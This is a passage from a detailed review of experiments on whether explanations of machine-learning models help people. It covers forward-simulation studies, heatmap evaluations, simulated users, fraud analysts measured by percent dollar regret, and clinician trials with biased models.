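Buçinca and colleagues suspect the two tasks gave different results because people can't predict the AI without studying its explanation, but can decide about a plate of food without reading the explanation. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations, eight preferred the photographs, as participants in the proxy task had. This fits the theory, but the group was small, and the two online tasks differed in other ways. Only the proxy task revealed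 the true fat content, and it paid $2 instead of $5. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict what a model will do also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula used either two or eight features, and people either saw it or did not. The predictions were the same in all four of these arms, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

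The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four arms and in a fifth arm with no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so that presentation would rank first if forward simulation were the only test.

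It did not lead to better estimates. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people whose eight-feature formula was hidden, although they would all have done better on average by following it. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, found the same thing.

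Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for this. The numbers in the formula might distract people from the odd layout, or people who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction might be anchored to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and warned half of them about the unusual apartments. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the formula made smaller corrections, as before, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Distraction is the more likely reason, since the effect returned when people had made no guess that could anchor them.

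This is stronger evidence against forward simulation as a general proxy than the food experiment, because the presentation that made the model easiest to predict also made its mistakes harder to correct. However, the evidence comes from a few strange apartments and one simple model, and a short warning removed the problem. A readable formula can also help a developer find faults, even if it distracts a buyer who is pricing one apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments by looking at the formula and seeing that it valued extra bathrooms too highly.

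### Do explanations even help people predict a model?

Forward simulation can be too easy if people see an explanation of the same input they are tested on. For example, LIME's explanation comes with a predicted probability, so people can read off the answer without learning anything about the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones explained to them.

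Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some of the students worked with a model that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and others with a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students first studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that a student who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

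They also ran a counterfactual test. Students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. The students predicted first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

The experiment compared five methods: LIME, Anchor, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the output, Prototype compares the input to a known case, and Composite combines the other four methods. Students took 39 tests in total, some of them taking two, and only two improvements were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points from about 71%, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points from about 63%. No method clearly helped with the film reviews.

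The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other methods might have had modest benefits that were too small for the experiment to detect. The two positive results are also shaky. Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons (five methods, each on two kinds of data and two kinds of test), and at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out positive by chance.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objects to this design because the round with explanations always came second and used the same inputs, so students could have improved through practice. No group did both rounds without explanations, which would have shown whether practice alone helped. But practice can't have mattered much, since it should have helped with every method and several showed no gain.

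Forward simulation can also fail to show a benefit because people already predict the model well. This happened when *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) adapted Hase and Bansal's procedure to a model that flags unusual reviews. Accuracy was already high before participants saw any explanations, and the explanations brought no overall benefit.

### Do computed scores predict what helps people?

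Colin and colleagues gave each person only one condition, so practice in one condition could not affect results in another. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, and their three main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening. Each person had three training sessions with five images and the model's outputs. After each session, they predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps. One group trained without heatmaps, six each trained with heatmaps from a different method, and one trained with a placebo. Each group had about 30 people for each of three tasks.

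The measure of usefulness compares people who trained with and without explanations. If $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is a person's prediction for image $x$ after training on $K$ explained examples, $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction after the same training without explanations, and $f(x)$ is the model's output, then

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. Colin and colleagues combined the values from the three sessions into a single score.

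In the first task, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. After the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34. Two other methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, also helped significantly. In the second task, the model sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for non-experts to distinguish. Three methods helped significantly, with combined scores of 1.11 to 1.13. One of them was plain gradients, which had been among the worst in the first task. In the third task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the methods helped.

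So even when people tested the methods, the ranking did not carry over from one set of images to another. Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with the deletion score, a measure of faithfulness. Methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf images scored among the best.

Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which part of the image the model uses but not which feature of that part. If a heatmap highlights the ears, people still don't know whether the model uses their shape, width or something else. This fits the finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. That correlation was strong, but with only three tasks it can't establish the cause. If the explanation is right, more faithful heatmaps would not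 help with foxes.

One weakness of this comparison is that the methods differ in more than faithfulness. Some produce a smooth blob and others scattered dots, which could affect how well people understand them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only the correctness of the heatmaps. They generated jagged curves, each with a peak or valley hidden at a random position, and a simulated AI labelled peaks "A" and valleys "B". The curves also had random bumps of a similar size, so people could hardly find the hidden peak or valley without the heatmap. A fully correct heatmap was centred on it, while less correct ones were shifted to the side and overlapped it by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

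The participants were 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, about 50 for each level of heatmap correctness. They predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without feedback. Average accuracy on the second set was 69% with heatmaps that were 100% correct, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were clearly less accurate with 70% correct heatmaps than with 85% or 100% correct ones. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%.

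The correctness of the heatmaps therefore mattered, but it wasn't enough. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and only 14 could describe the rule. The experiment had no arm without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor ones misled people or were just useless.

The two results are compatible. A heatmap that misses much of the relevant region gives people little to learn from, and a good faithfulness test should detect that omission. But a method that scores slightly better than others may not help people more, especially if its heatmaps are harder to read. Baer and colleagues and Colin and colleagues both measured help as improvement in forward simulation, so even a computed score that predicted this improvement well would only have been shown to predict another proxy.

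### Ratings and placebos

An even easier substitute is to ask people whether an explanation is good. Hase and Bansal had students rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so there could be a small relationship. The ratings may still have some use for comparing methods. LIME got the highest average rating on both kinds of data and was the only method that clearly helped on the census data. But the Composite method was also among the best rated, and it had no clear effect.

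In the experiment with the curves, 59% of people given fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were hardly better than guessing. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This makes it hard to use ratings to find bad explanations, since the ratings were least informative when the explanations were bad.

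People may also like an explanation because it hides a problem. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The placebo in Colin and colleagues' experiment was a heatmap of the parts of an image that naturally catch the eye, computed without using the model. If heatmaps helped only by making people more engaged, this one should have helped too. It scored 0.95 on huskies, 1.02 on leaves and 0.94 on foxes, so engagement alone does not explain the gains from the real heatmaps on the first two tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small, and on leaves the placebo did slightly better than no explanation. Experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations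 provide stronger evidence of harm. In one that Baer and colleagues review, such explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help.

### Programs that stand in for people

A simulated user is a program that does the user's task with the information the user would see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed training a separate program for each explanation method under consideration. Suppose the task is to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The researcher generates many cases with known answers, trains one program on the inputs and outputs alone, and trains another that also gets the explanations. If $A$ is a program's accuracy on new cases, $x$ the input, $f(x)$ the model's output and $E(x)$ the explanation, the quantity of interest is

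$$A\bigl(x,f(x),E(x)\bigr)-A\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)$$

This has the same form as the incremental effect in a user study, but it measures how much usable information the explanation adds for the program.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the task just described and on one where the user must detect a fault in a model's training data. In the faulty data, the average age, 38, had replaced the real age of 10% of high-income people. For each task they also recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 per arm, who practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more.

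Besides LIME, they tested SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features, and GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The programs' figures come from the runs with the most data.

| Task and explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Would the output rise? SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Would the output rise? GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
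| Would the output rise? No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Are the ages faulty? SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Are the ages faulty? GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Are the ages faulty? LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Are the ages faulty? Model output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large gaps for the programs correspond to significant gaps for people, and the best method depends on the task. LIME helps with the first task because its weights approximate how the output changes near the input. SHAP values instead measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model's predicted income rises until the age of 50 and then falls slowly. At 55, age might still have a positive SHAP value because the prediction is above average, even though another year would lower the prediction. People who took the positive value to mean that predicted income rises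 with age would get the answer wrong.

The programs also helped Chen and colleagues design the study with people. On the second task, the programs were less accurate when each question contained ten cases or fewer, because so few cases didn't reveal the fault. The researchers therefore gave people 1,000 cases at a time, summarised in scatter plots. Without the simulation, a researcher might have shown people only a handful of explanations and blamed SHAP when people failed the task.

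However, small differences between programs did not predict differences between people. On the first task, the program with SHAP did slightly better than the one without an explanation, while people with SHAP did slightly worse than people without one. The programs were also far more accurate than people in every arm, so a program's high score doesn't mean that people can use the explanation.

Chen and colleagues also compared their programs with Hase and Bansal's students on forward simulation. Both were most accurate with LIME, followed by Anchor and then no explanation. This agreement is less impressive because the programs were given the explanation of the same input whose output they were predicting, so LIME's weights may have revealed the answer. Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided this in their forward test. The accuracy figures they report for the students also match Hase and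 Bansal's results for census data, which combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

Knowing that LIME performs best on one task doesn't explain why, or help much in choosing a method for the next task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore gave simulated users explanations optimised for particular properties, such as faithfulness or robustness. The project resembles the search for hidden factors that Doshi-Velez, one of the co-authors, proposed with Kim in 2017. The simulated user was a program with explicit assumptions about how people learn and remember, which they chose over a more complex neural network.

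The simulations suggested that faithfulness matters for predicting a model's output and for checking whether it used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision, but that robustness matters more for predicting what happens when an input changes. The importance of an explanation's length depended on how much mental effort the simulated user could put in. Nofshin and colleagues made these predictions before running a study with people, which confirmed them. This is better evidence than finding a match afterwards. However, the simulated users were most accurate at predicting the decisions of the top-performing participants, so they may be a poor guide to people who are tired, careless or confused.

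### Ruling explanations out

Chen and colleagues intended their programs to help choose which explanations to test with people, not to replace the people. A negative result is more useful than a positive one for this purpose. If a well-trained program does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks the information the task requires, and a study with experts is unlikely to be worth the money.

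Even a negative result can be wrong if people know things the program doesn't. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight the metal token in the corner of an X-ray knows that the token is not a sign of pneumonia. A program would have to learn this from labelled examples, and might not get enough of them. A negative result is most reliable when the screen shows everything needed for the right answer, as when someone predicts how a model's output will change.

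A substitute is a poor guide to which of the explanations that pass the screening will work best. People may not read an explanation when making a decision, or they may be persuaded by it when the model is wrong. A simulated user that learns only to give correct answers has neither weakness unless the researchers build it in. The apartment experiments showed that forward simulation with lay people doesn't reliably identify the best explanation either.

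Simulated users also save the least money where the evidence for them is best. Chen and colleagues compared their programs with students and lay people, who are cheap to test. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heatmap method with lay people at about $50 per task. Simulating radiologists or fraud analysts would save far more, but a researcher would first need evidence that the program's results match those of the experts.

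## Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

In two experiments, professional fraud analysts used explanations while doing their own job. Jesus and colleagues published the first in 2021, and Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first, published the second in 2022. Both experiments used transactions from the same online merchant, the same three analysts and the same three explanation methods, but their conclusions were quite different.

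The merchant's fraud model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees to score each transaction from 0 to 1,000. Of the 231,362 transactions in the merchant's data from autumn 2019, the system automatically approved the 82.1% that scored below 500 and declined the 3.2% that scored above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag. They therefore work mostly on cases where the model is unsure, and explanations have to account for middling scores.

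The explanation methods were LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a transaction down each tree and attributes each change in predicted risk to the feature used at that split. Each explanation listed six features, and the methods' lists often differed. In the 2021 experiment, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 available features in the whole experiment, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them.

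### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 transactions from the review range, for which the merchant already knew the outcome, and chose them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score, and then 300 for each explanation method, with both the score and an explanation. They could only accept or decline each transaction. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 per method to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss smaller benefits.

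| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts were about 15 seconds faster but barely more accurate than a coin toss. Jesus and colleagues suggest this may be because all the transactions were close to the model's threshold, where its score is least certain. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Jesus and colleagues counted it as significant because they had set their significance threshold at 10%.

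Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but still below 62%. The 2021 paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between any explanation method and the score alone, though Amarasinghe and colleagues mistakenly write that it attributed a statistically significant increase to the explanations. The mistake is easy to make because the 8.7-point gain with SHAP would have a p-value of about 0.06 if it were the only comparison, but it fails the 10% threshold after a correction for testing three methods.

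The finding that analysts decide best without the model also depends on the unrealistic share of fraud in the sample. The analysts were much better at approving legitimate transactions than at catching fraud, so a sample that is half fraud gives heavy weight to their errors on fraud. If they had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, the real rate among the transactions they review, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Data alone would have dropped from first place to fourth. People may decide differently when fraud is rarer, so these figures are only a guide.

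### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for testing whether explanations are useful in practice. The experiment must use the real task and measure performance against the organisation's goals for it. The data must come from the real setting. The participants must be the experts who do the task there. The inference must be sound, which requires the right experimental arms, enough cases and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty. They credit these requirements to *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020), which lists the problem, the data and the users as the three elements of a complete evaluation and separately asks for control groups.

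They argue that every existing study fails at least one of these requirements. For example, the anaesthesia study falls short on inference because it had no arm with predictions alone. The 2021 fraud experiment had the right arms, but its task differed from the analysts' real work because it included too much fraud and its main measure, accuracy, ignored what each error would cost the merchant.

So they repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate, 500 new transactions in each arm, two placebo arms and interviews afterwards. Analysts could now also escalate a transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The experimenters assumed that the colleague would always get the answer right but take an extra ten minutes.

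### Percent dollar regret

Their main measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. It starts from what each decision is worth on an order of value $v$:

- **An approved legitimate order** earns $v$ now and an expected $\lambda v$ in future business from the customer. With $\lambda=3$, a $100 order is worth $400.
- **A blocked legitimate order** is not a total loss, since the customer may pay another way. If the merchant loses the sale with probability $\beta=0.5$ and the customer's future business with probability $\delta=0.1$, it keeps $(1-\beta)v+(1-\delta)\lambda v$, or $320. The mistake costs the remaining $80, which is $(\beta+\delta\lambda)v$.
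- **A blocked fraud** neither earns nor loses anything.
- **An approved fraud** costs $cv$. The merchant refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it may attract more fraud or penalties from card processors. With $c=3$, a $100 fraud costs $300.

The most the merchant can earn is $(1+\lambda)v$ on every legitimate order. Subtracting what it actually earns leaves only the cost of the errors:

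$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\displaystyle\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}}v_i+c\sum_{\text{approved fraud}}v_i}{(1+\lambda)\displaystyle\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}v_i}$$

Amarasinghe and colleagues write $\alpha$ instead of $c$ and set it to −3. That makes sense as revenue, since an approved fraud loses three times its price. But their regret formula adds the term, so the value there has to be 3, because with −3, missing a fraud would lower the regret.

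If an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, eight legitimate and two fraudulent, the possible revenue is $3,200. Blocking one legitimate order and getting everything else right gives a regret of 80/3,200, or 2.5%. If the only mistake is approving one fraudulent order, the regret is 300/3,200, or 9.4%, although accuracy is 90% in both cases. Approving everything gives 80% accuracy and a regret of 18.75%, while blocking everything gives only 20% accuracy but a similar regret of 20%.

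The experimenters estimated these costs from data and from talking to the analysts after the experiment. Setting them beforehand would have been better, but Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied the costs.

### What happened at the real fraud rate

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Escalated | Seconds per case |
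|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
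| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03), whereas in 2021 it had lowered accuracy by 11 points. The fraud rate can't fully explain the reversal, because in 2021 the analysts caught fewer frauds and blocked more legitimate sales when they saw the score. The small study arms in 2021 and the new option to escalate may also have contributed.

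The gain in accuracy hardly affected regret, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales but caught about the same share of frauds, and blocking a legitimate sale costs less than missing a fraud. Accuracy is also an odd measure here, since only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. Someone who approved them all would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from that of the other methods.

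None of the three methods significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per case with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They were also slower with irrelevant features, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.08). The ranking by speed changed between the two experiments, with LIME the slowest of the three methods in 2021 and the fastest in 2022.

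These times include ten minutes for each escalation, so in an arm of 500 cases, one more escalation adds 1.2 seconds to the average. Escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds with data alone and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. So about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own decisions became only about six seconds faster.

Without the escalation time, the average is about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with the three methods, and 49 to 53 with the placebos. Reading any explanation seems to take time, whether or not it is useful. TreeSHAP was 11 seconds slower than random features, and the difference in escalations accounts for all 11 seconds. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer another possible reason for the gap, that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos. This is doubtful,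 also because analysts who were ignoring the explanations should not have needed longer than with the score alone.

The analysts were "sure" of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score, and more than ten points above that with explanations. They also rated the available information more highly. Because the arms came in a fixed order, practice could have raised their confidence, but it fell back to about the score-only level with placebo explanations. They also rated the information in the placebo arm lower than data alone, although it included the same data plus the score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a useless one, but this ability did not make them escalate more, and the real explanations gave them no measurable advantage in their decisions.

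### How much the null result rules out

A failure to find a benefit means little if the experiment was too small to detect one. For a difference in accuracy between two arms, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

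Analysts achieved 82.2% with the score. From that baseline, an experiment with 500 decisions per arm can reliably detect a difference of about 6 to 7 points. Detecting a rise of 3 points, to 85.2%, would require about 2,400 decisions per arm. At a minute per decision, seven arms of that size would take 280 hours, or more than 93 hours for each of the three analysts, while the 3,500 decisions in the actual experiment would take about 58 hours in total.

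The results still make it unlikely that any of the three explanation methods improves accuracy by more than five points over the score alone. The rough 90% intervals for the effect are −4.3 to +3.7 points for TreeSHAP, −5.3 to +2.7 for TreeInterpreter, and −2.9 to +4.9 for LIME.

It would have been better to decide in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter, and then test whether the effect was smaller than that. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) did this in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, where 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that someone earned more than $50,000. Their accuracy was 59% when they saw the model's confidence score and 61% when they also saw a SHAP explanation, and the test showed that the effect was smaller than the chosen limit of five points. However, the students saw each case first without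 SHAP and then with it, so they may have tended to repeat their first answer, which would bring the two figures closer together.

We can learn much less from the fraud experiment about regret, the outcome that Amarasinghe and colleagues cared about most. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* and reported 90% intervals for regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about 2.4 points to an increase of about 3.4, so TreeSHAP might have cut the merchant's losses by a quarter or raised them by a third without the effect being detectable in the experiment.

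The share of frauds caught is even harder to estimate precisely, because each arm contained only about 75 frauds. A difference would have to be around 23 percentage points to be reliably detectable. The share analysts caught was 9 to 11 percentage points lower with each of the three methods than with the score alone. This could be due to chance, but a real drop of that size would be expensive.

All these calculations treat the decisions as independent, but the same three people made all of them and their habits affected every arm, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Amarasinghe and colleagues respond that these were all the analysts available in that deployment. They also ran a regression that controlled for the analyst and the transaction value, and found almost the same slowdowns. This is a reasonable defence of the results for this team, but it doesn't show how other analysts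 would respond.

The regression also can't correct for the order of the arms, because all the analysts went through them in the same order. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, so they may have spent some of the extra time getting used to explanations in general. Varying the order between analysts would have helped to separate this from the effect of TreeSHAP itself, even with only three people.

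The number of comparisons is another reason for caution about the slowdowns. Comparing three methods with the score on seven outcomes (regret, time, escalations and four measures of accuracy) makes 21 tests. If explanations had no effect, about two of these would be significant at a 10% threshold by chance, and two were. I still think explanations probably slow analysts down, since six more lines take time to read, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

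### Simulated analysts

Martin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the simulated users Chen and colleagues had proposed would have predicted the result. They trained a separate random forest for each explanation method on 1,000 transactions, and another that used only the data and the score. Each forest then classified 500 transactions. For the three explanation methods, these were the same transactions the analysts had judged.

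| | Model's own decisions: regret | Simulated analysts: regret | Real analysts: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no explanation | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The 9.2% figure differs slightly from the original paper's 8.9%, perhaps because Martin and colleagues processed the data differently. They found no significant differences between the simulated analysts, just as there were none between the real ones. They take this as initial evidence that simulations could help researchers select explanations before a study with people.

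This evidence is weak, since two small experiments can both miss the same benefit. The simulated analysts' regret was 2.6 points lower with TreeInterpreter than without an explanation, while the real analysts did slightly worse with it. Neither difference is significant, but the simulated and real results don't agree very closely. The simulations also added little information about individual decisions, since they predicted which transactions the real analysts would call fraudulent about as well as the original fraud score did.

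The model doesn't use the explanations, so its regret, shown in the first column, should vary between rows only because the transactions differ. It was much higher on the transactions shown with LIME than on the others, which suggests that those transactions happened to be harder. The analysts' poor result with LIME may therefore have little to do with LIME. Showing the same transactions to different analysts in different arms would have reduced this problem.

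### What the analysts wanted

Martin and colleagues also tried using explanations to replace the whole transaction, so that the analyst would see only the score and six features. The simulated analysts' regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%), but it rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A short summary might therefore save time without losing much information, at least with TreeInterpreter.

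Martin and colleagues tested whether such a summary would suit the real analysts by asking them to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each feature was to various reasons for calling a transaction fraudulent or legitimate. The features the methods had picked averaged between 2.05 and 2.21 for fraudulent transactions, but only 1.22 to 1.28 for legitimate ones. The analysts said that when a transaction is legitimate, all the features matter about equally. This is a problem for any list of six features, because most of the transactions the analysts review are legitimate. An analyst might approve an order because nothing about it looks wrong, which is hard to show by highlighting a few features.

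In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts asked for two improvements, neither of which the experiments had tested. They wanted more context for the highlighted features, such as how these compared with past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust the explanations. They also wanted the explanations to change the screen itself to direct them to the relevant information, instead of giving them more to read.

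The analysts also pointed out that they get feedback on their decisions at work and improve as a result, but the experiment gave them none. Explanations might become more useful once people have learned which ones to trust. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest testing this by letting analysts practise in each arm and giving them a performance review before measurements begin.

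## Trials with clinicians and factory inspectors

Both fraud experiments relied on the same three analysts, who were the whole team. Researchers who test explanations on doctors can recruit far more people, sometimes several hundred for one trial. Most of these trials use vignettes, short descriptions of a patient that often come with test results or an image. Clinicians read each vignette on a screen and choose a diagnosis or treatment.

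### Anaesthesiologists with and without the whole system

The anaesthesia study that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised had no arm with predictions alone, so it could not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of a 2018 journal article, describes a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen. Its explanation splits the predicted odds into factors that multiply together. In one example, a high body-mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, giving about 2.4 times the normal odds.

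Lundberg and colleagues had five practising anaesthesiologists watch replays of recorded operations and estimate the risk of hypoxaemia. Each had the system's help on about half of the cases. The researchers scored how well the estimates separated cases with hypoxaemia from cases without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with prediction and explanation | System alone |
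|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

With the system's help, the doctors closed 70% to 80% of the gap between their performance and the system's, but a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the system's estimate would have done better still. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors moved away from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded the doctors to accept most of the system's correction, or they may have accepted that much anyway. The explanations could even have held them back by giving them reasons to disagree.

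A trial arm that showed only the number, without an explanation, would have been especially useful because Lundberg is also the main author of SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the dominant explanation method for these models.

### Can explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

In guidance from the early 2020s, regulators called for medical AI models to include explanations, expecting these to reduce the harm from the models' errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this expectation in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023.

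The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician saw nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the main outcome was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

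Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions without explanations. Two of the vignettes had no AI predictions, and clinicians' accuracy on these, 73.0%, served as the baseline. Another six included predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% interval |
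|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model and explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
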